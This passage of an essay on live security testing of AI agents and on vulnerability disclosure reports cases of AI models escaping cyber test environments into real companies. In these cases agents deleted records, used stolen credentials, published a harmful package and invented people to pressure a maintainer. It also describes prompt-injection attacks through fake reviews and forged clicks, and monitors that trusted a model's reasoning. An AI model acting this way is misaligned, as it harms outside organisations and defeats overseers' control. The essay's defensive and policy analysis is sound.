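The study also had no control group, such as a set of agents with stricter permissions facing the same attacks, so nobody can say how many of the failures came from the unusually generous permissions. OpenClaw's security advice is not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly, but the whole experiment consisted of doing so. The Kimi and Claude agents were on different servers and had different owners, so the two models can't be safely compared. Before a software update on 10 February, scheduled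 tasks often failed to run, and people prompted most of what the agents did, so the study is better evidence of what people can talk an agent into than of what agents do when left alone.

### Tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. One method is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester builds a network for a made-up company, hides secret information on one machine, and tells the model to get it. Here the model is both the attacker and the thing under test. Since everything in the network is invented, this should be one of the safest settings for testing, provided the model can't get out of the network.

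On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered the systems of real organisations, three in total. The security firm Irregular ran the test environment in all three cases. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

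The most serious harm was to a company whose website had the same name as a fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic (2026) added that the model had also deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks invented names against real ones but missed this match because the site was not widely known.

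In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and was installed by fifteen outside systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

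While preparing records for an outside review in August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Other companies had used the same testing firm. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

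Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. According to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two, and each time it stopped after determining that the company was real. It reportedly retrieved no information, as Kerns (2026) notes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

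The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of accident, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

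| Tester | Outsiders affected | When it happened | When the tester learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Three organisations, and other systems that installed the package | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Unnamed third parties | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Google | Three companies | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September |
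| Meta | One company | Before August 2026 | By 5 August | 5 August |
| AISI | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August |

#### How long notice took

Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after it had identified the first three incidents. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The three-day delay, which included a weekend, is tolerable, but the records of the break-ins had already sat unread for much longer: up to three months, except in the January case, where it was about seven months. AISI did better because data leaving one of its machines set off a general security alarm, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, although some of the activity had started three days earlier.

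According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google knew about its incidents in late July but did not think they required public disclosure, because the model had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time. This reasoning overlooks how publication helps other testers find their own incidents. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had announced its own accident, and the search uncovered incidents that the victims had missed.

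An initial scan that finds no incidents is also less reassuring than it sounds. METR (2026), the independent evaluation organisation investigating Anthropic's incidents, reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents attacking outsiders. That is good news, but Anthropic's initial scan had missed the January case. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

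#### How rare the accidents were

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular also puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and says the problem usually arose late, after hundreds of steps. But testers do many runs, and at one in 23,500, a tester who does 10,000 has a roughly 35 percent chance of at least one break-in.

The runs were not independent, although that figure is calculated as if they were. Four of the six attacked the same company because of the same unlucky name. Much of the risk seems to come from the design of particular exercises, so a tester learns more from checking each exercise than from an average rate.

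### Whether the models could have held back

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had received false information about where they were. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

There is fairly strong evidence from Mythos 5 that testers can't count on a model to notice when it has left the test, or to follow an instruction at the top of the prompt for a thousand steps. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from a run on its own, and the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs of real systems in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from points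 near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when three more steps had passed.

Anthropic had not anticipated this. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so repeating the test, however many times, cannot establish what they would do on a real system.

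A model that can often tell a copy from the real thing may behave well in one and badly in the other, and a tester who uses only copies won't find out. This is the best argument for live testing to come out of the year's accidents.

This argument supports using realistic targets, which don't have to belong to strangers. A tester can rent ordinary servers, register real web addresses, fill the databases with invented records, and restrict the network to connections with those addresses. The model may still recognize the setup as a test, since invented records tend to look invented, but it would at least interact with real machines on the internet.

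Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it understates what they could do with a model's help. AISI had allowed access partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. Some tests will justify access, but probably few need the whole internet.

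### Agents as testers

Some researchers now use an agent to carry out the attack because it costs less than hiring a human expert. An agent might look for faults in thousands of small projects that could never afford an expert.

Happe, Cito and Wachter say that nobody can fully predict what such a tester will do or how it will affect the systems and people it reaches. They add that its makers can't know who will use it, or for what, because the tool supplies much of the skill.

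The AISI incident illustrates the uncertainty about actions and impact. The staff set a puzzle, and the result was a campaign against a volunteer. In the Linux experiment, two researchers had at least decided to send flawed code to maintainers and could be held to account for that decision. Nobody at AISI had made such a decision, but a maintainer still had to catch the code. The agents also affected one another. One left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

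This also complicates consent. Rules of engagement usually name the permitted targets and methods, but an operator who agrees to be tested by an agent can't know which methods it will use. It would be more honest to ask her to consent to limits that software enforces, such as which addresses the agent can reach, how many messages it can send, and how long it can run.

In 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked open-source projects and described its activity as research. The description gave the projects nothing they could check. Nakibly and Babo refuse to excuse planted commands merely because they are labelled as tests, and their position makes sense for direct attacks too, since the label is just as hard to verify. A claim to be research is more credible when it comes with a person's name, an agreement with the project, and a way to stop the testing.

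### Which safeguards would have helped

Nearly all the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google seem to have come from an open connection, and checking that the test machines really were offline would have prevented those. The check would not have helped AISI, which had left the connection open deliberately, or OpenAI, whose models broke through the barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside testers of its less restricted models to use several layers of protection, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.

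Two of the other rules are less obvious. Testers should phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, because a description can be false. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, since a model that can't finish by the intended route is more likely to look for another. Some of the AISI agents that misbehaved had received prompts that made the challenge look impossible within its limits, although others misbehaved with proper instructions. On a smaller scale, Ash similarly had no way to delete one email and ended up resetting its whole mail set-up.

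A stop control would probably have helped more than anything except isolation. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the harmful package at around its 1,400th. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a fairly slow monitor would have had time to end them. A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it examines. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The January incident suggests that the agent also needs to be able to give up at any point.

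The ordinary precautions of a careful live test cover different parts of the problem.

| Safeguard | Where it helped or would have helped | What it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's own accounts and machines | When Ash reset its email, the loss stayed within the study | Break-ins by an agent that can reach other people's systems |
| Seeded data, meaning invented records planted for the test | The secret Ash was protecting was a made-up password | The exposure of the real company's database |
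| Spending and rate limits | The looping agents in *Agents of Chaos*; the scan of 9,000 targets | A single well-aimed intrusion |
| A stop control with live monitoring | Mythos 5 at Anthropic; the days of activity at AISI | Harm done before the monitor reacts |
| Logs | Anthropic could identify its victims months later | Anything, unless someone reads them in time |
| A contact list | AISI and GitHub could have started the clean-up sooner | The intrusion itself |
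| Clean-up between runs and afterwards | AISI's later agents could not have reused accounts left by an earlier one | Copies that outsiders have already made |

Rate limits deserve more attention than they get, because much of the burden on outsiders comes from the volume of requests. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases. Willison suspects these agents belonged to the same group that had defaced another wiki during training. No single query did any damage. A cap of a few hundred requests per run would have kept the load trivial, and someone would have noticed an agent that hit it.

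Clean-up is the safeguard testers most often leave until last. After its test, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. This depended on the cooperation of a large company. A tester whose agent writes to a dozen small sites might find nobody to ask for help, which is a reason to decide before the test where the agent may write.

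These commitments are still mostly voluntary. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of the most advanced models. Such rules might not cover a small security firm that tests other people's agents, and the same precautions are harder to apply in that setting.

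Limits on a live test are harder to apply to a stranger's agent, because whoever runs the agent controls most of them. In *Agents of Chaos* the researchers could switch off a machine, read its logs and see what the agent had sent. Someone who tests a stranger's agent controls only the text she plants. She can't cap the agent's spending or replace the real messages in its mailbox with invented ones, and if it starts writing to the operator's customers, she can't stop it and may never know. The operator's permission therefore has practical as well as moral value, because an operator who has agreed to a test can tighten the agent's limits while it runs and be ready to shut the agent off.

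## When to tell the vendor and when to publish

When a test exposes a fault, the tester has to decide how long to keep it from the public. A private report gives defenders a head start, but in the meantime users don't know they are at risk, and some criminals may have found the fault already.

Security researchers have argued about when to publish vulnerabilities since at least the early 1990s, when many felt that vendors ignored private reports. The Bugtraq mailing list, founded in 1993, gave them a place to publish full details. This practice, known as full disclosure, pushed vendors to fix vulnerabilities, but it also gave working attacks to anyone who subscribed. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise, because the vendor is told first but can't delay publication indefinitely.

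### Three views on timing

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for faults in widely used software, is the best-known defender of disclosure deadlines. Willis (2025), writing for the team, points out that a fault is fixed for users only when they install the patch, not when one company passes it to another. The team uses deadlines to speed up both the repair and its adoption. Willis accepts that the policy will inconvenience a few vendors, but thinks a simple and consistent rule is worth it.

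Some maintainers think embargoes are becoming impractical and want to publish sooner. Stanley (2026), who handles reports for large open-source projects, makes this case in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. AI tools have produced so many reports that handling them all in private leads to accidents that break embargoes early. Developers also paste embargoed reports into public AI services to get through the work. If a report were public from the start, many more people could help fix the bug. And if one person found a bug by asking a language model, others have probably found it the same way and kept quiet.

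Stanley's colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid AI companies to learn from customers' prompts, that new data takes about six months to reach a model, and that searching for bugs with AI is slow and expensive. He decided to keep using embargoes, but only where necessary.

For AI agents, an additional argument for early publication is that attackers already know the general method. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke agents in about ten days in July 2026, and traces all four attacks to the same pattern. If that is right, keeping a fifth attack secret hides little from criminals, while users who heard about it could disconnect their mailboxes immediately.

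However, one of Constantin's examples shows the limits of this argument. The firm Manifold Security found that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser, did not check whether a click came from a real person. Any other browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make the agent read the user's email. A criminal who knew about prompt injection would still have had to discover the missing check.

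The third view is more about what to publish than when. Its supporters would publish the finding and the defence but withhold the working attack text, or give it only to researchers who ask. Most readers need to know that an agent is at risk and how to protect it, but very few need a text that hijacks it. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check the result. Researchers can combine this view with either of the other two, and many do.

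### The usual procedure

The CERT/CC guide divides disclosure into discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, mainly how it receives reports and publishes advisories. Its companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how the vendor investigates and fixes vulnerabilities internally. ISO/IEC 29147 sets no single deadline, so finders and coordinators choose their own.

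The process starts with a private report that names the product and version and explains how to reproduce the fault. A report about an agent should also give the date, the number of attempts and the number that worked.

The vendor then acknowledges the report. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells volunteers to reply quickly, even if they have nothing substantial to say, and to promise only a timeframe they can keep. It also warns that GitHub's private advisories have no field for a disclosure date, so the two sides have to agree on one themselves. Some vendors never answer. In August 2026, according to The Hacker News, CERT/CC published two unpatched flaws in Kaltura's video player because it had been unable to reach the company. CERT/CC advised administrators to restrict outside access to the vulnerable component.

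The vendor then triages the report, deciding whether the fault is real and how serious it is. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, says that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce it. This step can easily go wrong with agents. An injection that works 8 percent of the time has a 43 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so an employee who tries it ten times may well close a valid report.

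The disclosure deadline runs while the vendor works on a fix. CERT/CC usually allows 45 days, and Project Zero allows 90. Under Project Zero's "90+30" policy, if the vendor releases a fix within the 90 days, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing details so that users can install the update. Otherwise, the team publishes at the deadline. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that Project Zero added a 14-day grace period in 2015, after it had exposed unfixed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products. To qualify, a vendor had to give a release date before the 90 days ran out, and that date had to fall within the grace period.

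Project Zero and CERT/CC both make exceptions for faults that attackers are already using. Project Zero shortens its 90-day deadline to seven days, and CERT/CC may publish earlier than planned. Keeping a fault secret protects fewer people once attackers know about it, and users who know about it can at least switch off the affected system.

Finally, the vendor or finder publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, the fix and any workaround, usually with a CVE number. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a short notice about a week after each report, giving the vendor, product, reporting date and deadline but no technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, updated on 3 November 2026, lists faults reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis says such a notice serves as an alert without giving attackers a blueprint.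 In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change.

Early notices would let people who run agents tighten permissions while they wait for a fix. But such notices would be riskier for agents than for the chips and drivers that Project Zero has recently studied. Finding a fault in a driver takes rare skill even for someone who knows it is there, whereas anyone who hears that a particular shopping agent has an unfixed fault can immediately try well-known prompt injections on it. A notice that names the permission to switch off, but not the kind of attack, seems a reasonable compromise.

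### Two papers that made opposite choices

Two papers from 2026 show how differently researchers apply these norms to language models. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a few fake reviews can steer an agent that recommends services. An attacker might post a review that accuses a tour guide of abandoning a family during a medical emergency, then praises the attacker's own company. The agent rules out the honest guide on safety grounds and recommends the attacker's company. Filters that look for instructions to the agent mostly let the review through because it contains none.

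According to the ethics statement, the researchers handled this attack as a vulnerability. Before releasing any materials, they notified the provider of every model they had tested and the vendors of four browser agents and two filters. Each notice included a defence and began a ninety-day embargo, which they extend where a fix is under way. After the embargo, they will give the full set of attack texts only to people who request it for research. The paper includes one shortened example of each type and the complete defence, so that defenders don't have to wait.

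In *ADVERSA* (March 2026), Owiredu-Ashley tested chat models, not agents. One model tried to persuade Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to produce harmful material and succeeded in four of 15 conversations, for example by presenting the request as academic research. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the vendors before publication, reasoning that such framings were widely known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability, but withheld the exact prompts because they could help people misuse the models.

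*ADVERSA* withholds the exact wording of its four prompts but did not send them to the vendors, and these decisions are hard to reconcile. If the wording would help attackers enough to justify secrecy, it would probably help the vendors too, since they could add it to their tests. Sending the prompts to three companies would have taken an hour. Owiredu-Ashley could fairly answer that one conversation for each combination of model and task is thin evidence, and that vendors already have plenty of similar reports. But vendors can discard weak reports, and they had no chance to use this one. Withholding the prompts also protects less than it seems, because the paper announces the release of the trained attacker model that writes such prompts.

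Zendel and colleagues have a more consistent policy, but it has two weaknesses. First, a criminal could imitate the printed examples, since the attack requires only the ability to post reviews. Holding back the full set mainly denies attackers a ready-made collection. Second, the embargo could continue indefinitely if a fix being "under way" is enough to extend it. A vendor can finish repairing a missing permission check, but it may work on prompt injection for as long as it sells agents. Project Zero's old rule is better here because the vendor has to name a date.

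### Can vendors fix these faults within an embargo?

Defenders of deadlines assume that most vendors can fix faults in time, and for conventional software they have good evidence. Security Magazine quotes Project Zero's announcement that, by the start of 2020, vendors had resolved 97.7 percent of its reports within 90 days. There are bad exceptions, such as three faults in Voyager, a package for building websites, which The Hacker News reports were still open in late January 2025, more than four months after the finders had reported them. But Project Zero's figure suggests that 90 days is long enough for a well-staffed company that knows the deadline.

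No comparable figure exists for agents, and any such figure would depend a lot on what counts as an agent fault. Some faults are ordinary programming errors in the software around the model. OpenClaw reportedly fixed its inflated download counter within a day, and a programmer can make a browser extension check that a click is genuine. There is no reason to give vendors longer to fix these faults than to fix faults in any other software.

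Faults in how a model reads text are different, because the usual repair only makes the attack less likely to work. Zendel and colleagues wrote an instruction that tells the agent not to reject a company on safety grounds unless independent sources support the safety concern. It cut the attack's success rate from 68.4 percent to 3.6 percent across three models, and a vendor could add it in an afternoon. But one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, still chose the attacker's company 8.7 percent of the time. The instruction would also delay action on a true warning from a single customer until independent sources supported it. The researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew the rule and spread the fake warning over more accounts.

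#### Repairs that turn out to be partial

Vendors can also retrain a model on attacks that have worked, but training on more attacks does not always protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH attacked a small model with two automated tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tested each version with three attacks it had not been trained on. These attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in up to 11.

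Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which the original model was weak. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. They think this is partly because the tools kept rewording the same few tricks, so the model learned to resist little else. A vendor that trains on the exact text a tester sends may make the same mistake, then announce a fix that fails against a reworded attack.

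Repairs to conventional software can be incomplete too, and Project Zero's 2020 policy gives vendors no new deadline when they are. The team adds the details to the existing report, even if that report is already public. This rule would be severe for prompt injection, because almost every repair is incomplete. A fairer version would treat rewordings of the reported attack as part of the existing report and require a new report for a new technique. Testers and vendors will sometimes disagree about whether a technique is new.

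Timing is also difficult because a hosted model can change before a report is published. Zendel and colleagues used their hosted models between March and May 2026 and published in November. If an attack stops working, the tester can't tell from outside whether the vendor repaired the fault or replaced the model for other reasons. If it replaced the model, another replacement could bring the fault back. The tester should rerun the attack shortly before publication and give the dates of both tests, and the vendor should keep the attack in the tests it runs on each new model.

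Some vendors decline to repair a fault. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* page lists "Working as Intended" and "Won't Fix" alongside "Fixed" as categories for closed reports. An agent maker might say that its product is supposed to read web pages and act on them, and that users accept the risk. That is sometimes reasonable, but it removes the case for an embargo. If no repair is coming, further silence protects only the vendor's sales, unless attackers would gain much more from publication than users would. A tester who gets this answer can reasonably publish the behaviour and a workaround soon afterwards, but withhold the working attack text.

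#### When an attack still works one time in fifty

Suppose a vendor reduces an attack's success rate from 50 percent to 2 percent and calls the vulnerability fixed. That is an improvement, but an attacker who sends one message to each of 10,000 agents will still hijack about 200 of them. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts on one agent has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

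The measured rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Zorz describes a better training method that kept the success rate of standard attacks below half a percent on average in a public test framework. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 weak tasks. A vendor that quotes a low rate should therefore say how many attempts the attacker made and whether they could adapt. To be 95 percent confident that a rate is below 2 percent, a tester needs 149 failed attacks in a row, which calls for a copy of the agent.

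The harm an agent can do when an attack succeeds matters more than how often attacks succeed. A one-in-fifty success rate is tolerable if the result is a poor restaurant recommendation, but not if the agent sends a company's payroll to a stranger. No plausible amount of retraining will reduce that second risk to an acceptable level, so the vendor has to require approval for outgoing attachments or remove the agent's permission to send them.

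Vendors can usually make that kind of change within weeks, so it makes sense to base the embargo's length on the time needed to contain the damage. For most agent faults, this would justify an embargo closer to CERT/CC's 45 days than Project Zero's 90.

### Comparing 0, 30 and 90 days of silence

In this hypothetical example, 10,000 small businesses use the same email agent. A tester discovers that a planted message makes the agent forward invoices to a stranger. While the fault is secret, the few criminals who know of it hijack one business a day. Once the attack is public, criminals would hijack 20 a day if nobody took precautions, but 30 percent of the businesses read the news and switch off forwarding at once, which reduces the number to 14 a day. On day 60 the vendor repairs the agent for everyone and the attacks stop.

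If the tester publishes at once, criminals hijack 14 businesses a day for the 60 days until the repair arrives, or 840 in all. If she waits 30 days, they hijack 30 before publication and 420 after it, or 450 in all. If she waits 90 days, the repair arrives before publication and the total is 60. The table shows how these totals change when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Publish at once | After 30 days | After 90 days |
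|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 840 | 450 | 60 |
| The repair is ready on day 25 | 350 | 25 | 25 |
| No repair arrives (harm counted to day 120) | 1,680 | 1,290 | 510 |
| Criminals already know the attack and hijack 20 a day in secret | 840 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| After publication, 97 percent of businesses switch off forwarding | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| Publication makes the vendor finish within four days | 56 | 86 | 60 |

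Silence leads to less harm in the first three rows, and immediate publication does in the last three. One comparison explains most of the table. Let *s* be the number of victims per day while the fault is secret, *a* the number per day after publication if nobody reacts, and *w* the share of users who protect themselves after reading about it. If the repair date stays the same, another day of silence reduces harm only if *s* is less than *a*(1 − *w*). In the original example, *s* is 1 and *a*(1 − *w*) is 14, so waiting is better.

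People who favour early publication usually think that *s* is already high because the class of attack is known, or that *w* could be high because an operator can switch off a permission in a minute. The first belief needs evidence about the particular fault. The second is probably too optimistic for small businesses that don't follow security news, but it could be right if the vendor emailed every customer or switched the feature off itself.

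Withholding the attack text lowers *a*. If criminals with only a general description managed 5 hijackings a day instead of 20, immediate publication would be the better choice once more than 80 percent of businesses reacted. If the full text were public, more than 95 percent would have to react.

The secret rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because other people keep looking for the fault. If it starts at one a day and doubles every month, silence stops being worthwhile after about 114 days, so a 90-day embargo is still sensible. If AI tools help criminals enough that the rate doubles every week, silence stops being worthwhile on day 27. Nobody has measured the doubling time for agent faults, and the choice between a short and a long embargo depends on it more than on any other number here.

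The example also assumes that the vendor works equally hard whatever the tester does. Without a deadline, the vendor could take until day 200 instead of day 60. The coordinated view therefore sets a deadline even for vendors who seem cooperative.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best recent evidence on whether embargoes can work against AI-assisted attackers comes from ordinary software. PHP is a programming language used on about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let anyone without an account run code on a web server.

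Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that outside auditors had already raised one of the two flaws in 2024. The developers could not agree on a fix because every option risked breaking other software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws, and this time the danger was clear. Whittaker (2026) says in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that Calif had developed working attacks with some help from AI.

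| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 0 | Calif reports the flaws |
| 25 September | 45 | A developer proposes a repair |
| 17 October | 67 | First recorded attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 18 October | 68 | The developers finish the repair |
| 20 October | 70 | Details leak |
| 21 October | 71 | PHP releases the repair, a day early |

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the later dates of the repair. The repair changed 390 files because many parts of PHP relied on the behaviour that caused the flaw. A 30-day embargo would have ended two weeks before anyone had proposed a repair, and a 45-day embargo on the day of the proposal. Publishing on either date would have been disastrous for about two-thirds of the web.

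#### How the embargo broke

The leak came from people on or near the defenders' side. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, a forum user who posted about the flaws said they had not known of any restriction. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

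Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, had received the fix in advance so that it could prepare. Early on 21 October, it released packages containing the fix before PHP did. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of the work on PHP, complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Eric L. Barnes writes in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified the early release by citing reports of attacks. Barnes finds those reports unconvincing.

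Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, releasing the fix to one company's customers was a poor response. Chainguard could have pressed PHP to release it to everyone a few hours sooner. If the rules let any recipient leave an embargo whenever it heard a worrying rumour, vendors would be reluctant to share fixes in advance.

Partial leaks can also mislead administrators. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice, to turn off a setting that records the progress of file uploads, applied only to the less discussed of the two flaws. Administrators who followed it could believe they were safe while the other flaw was still open. An official warning with a correct workaround, ready to publish at any moment, would have helped them more than another day of secrecy.

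#### Whether AI makes long embargoes unsafe

Two facts support shorter embargoes. First, OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws during their own audits, so several groups reached them within months of one another. This weakens the reply Stanley received in April, that searching with AI is too slow and expensive for others to find the same bug. Second, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) attributes the observation to Amazon.

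Neither fact is decisive. The other finders were well-funded companies that reported what they found, so their discoveries are weak evidence of how many criminals had succeeded. Amazon recorded only an attempt, and its record doesn't show whether the person behind it had found the flaws independently, heard about them from someone inside the embargo, or was another researcher. The PHP Foundation examined several attack programs that circulated on the evening of 20 October and identified none that worked. At the end of the month, Whittaker concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. On this evidence, the 71 days of silence did much more good than harm, although the last few days were dangerous.

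AI-assisted attackers may matter more after publication. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the patch came out. The security firm Searchlight Cyber, whose researchers found another flaw, wp2shell, says attackers were actively exploiting it less than two days after the patch. In May 2026 the makers of Drupal, a tool for building websites, told administrators to reserve time for an update because attacks might follow within hours or days. Project Zero's extra 30 days are less useful if a criminal can ask a model to compare the old code with the new and explain the difference.

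Searchlight Cyber also says that its customers knew about wp2shell more than two days before the public did, and presents this as a benefit of being a customer. The early warning helps those customers, but each additional person who knows increases the risk to everyone else. A finder who sells early warnings has a financial reason to keep a vulnerability secret for longer and to tell more people about it. Vendors would do well to ask finders about such arrangements when agreeing to an embargo.

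PHP's developers also had to deal with incomplete repairs. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the 19 November release corrected one of the October fixes. The developers had disclosed a separate flaw on 23 October with a workaround, leaving the repair for the next routine release because the flaw affected only websites with an unusual configuration. This early publication by the vendor made sense because few users were at risk and each could remove the risk by changing one setting.

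Many agent faults resemble that second flaw more than PHP2Shell. An operator can turn off email forwarding without waiting for anyone, and advising this reveals little about how the attack works. The first workaround in the PHP2Shell advisory was to remove the limit on PHP's memory, and a skilled attacker would have known from that where to look. If the agent runs on the vendor's own computers, the vendor can also repair it for everyone at once, without distributing advance copies or publishing code that attackers could compare with the old version. People who install an agent such as OpenClaw themselves have to install the fix too, from a release that attackers can also read.

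A tester who reports an agent fault could therefore agree to a limit of 45 or 90 days and also write the public warning on the first day. The warning would name the permission to switch off and leave out the attack text. The tester and vendor would publish it early if they saw a real attack, if details leaked, or if a second person independently reported the same fault. A second report is the easiest of these to overlook because it looks like a duplicate, but it is also the vendor's best sign that the fault is getting easier to find.

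## Who should be told when the fault lies across several companies

An embargo is easiest to manage when one company can fix the fault, but a fault in an AI agent often involves four parties. Suppose an agent reads a planted email and sends a private file to a stranger. The model developer supplied a model that followed the planted instructions, the agent maker gave the model a tool for sending files, the mail service delivered the email, and the operator gave the agent access to the file. Any of them could have prevented the leak, and each can reasonably argue that another party should have done so.

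According to Constantin, Manifold Security rated the forged-click fault in Claude for Chrome as high severity, but critical for anyone who had switched on a mode in which the agent acts without asking, so the severity depended partly on the user's settings. Whoever found the fault still had an obvious company to tell, because only Anthropic could add the missing check on clicks, whereas with prompt injection it is seldom so clear which company is responsible for the fix.

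*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that people who attack AI systems to find faults concentrate on individual models and overlook what goes wrong between models, users and their surroundings. A tester who does this will probably report only to the model vendor, so the agent maker, who could have removed the tool, won't hear about the fault.

### Three views of who is responsible

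One view, drawn from the economics of accident law, is that the duty falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For agents, that is usually the agent maker. If 10,000 businesses use the same mail agent and each needs five minutes to turn off a permission, they will spend more than 800 hours in total, and many will never do it. The agent maker might need only a week to add an approval step for everyone. But the cheapest repair can also be the weakest. For example, adding a warning to an agent's standing instructions costs a company almost nothing, but an attacker may get past it by rewording the planted text.

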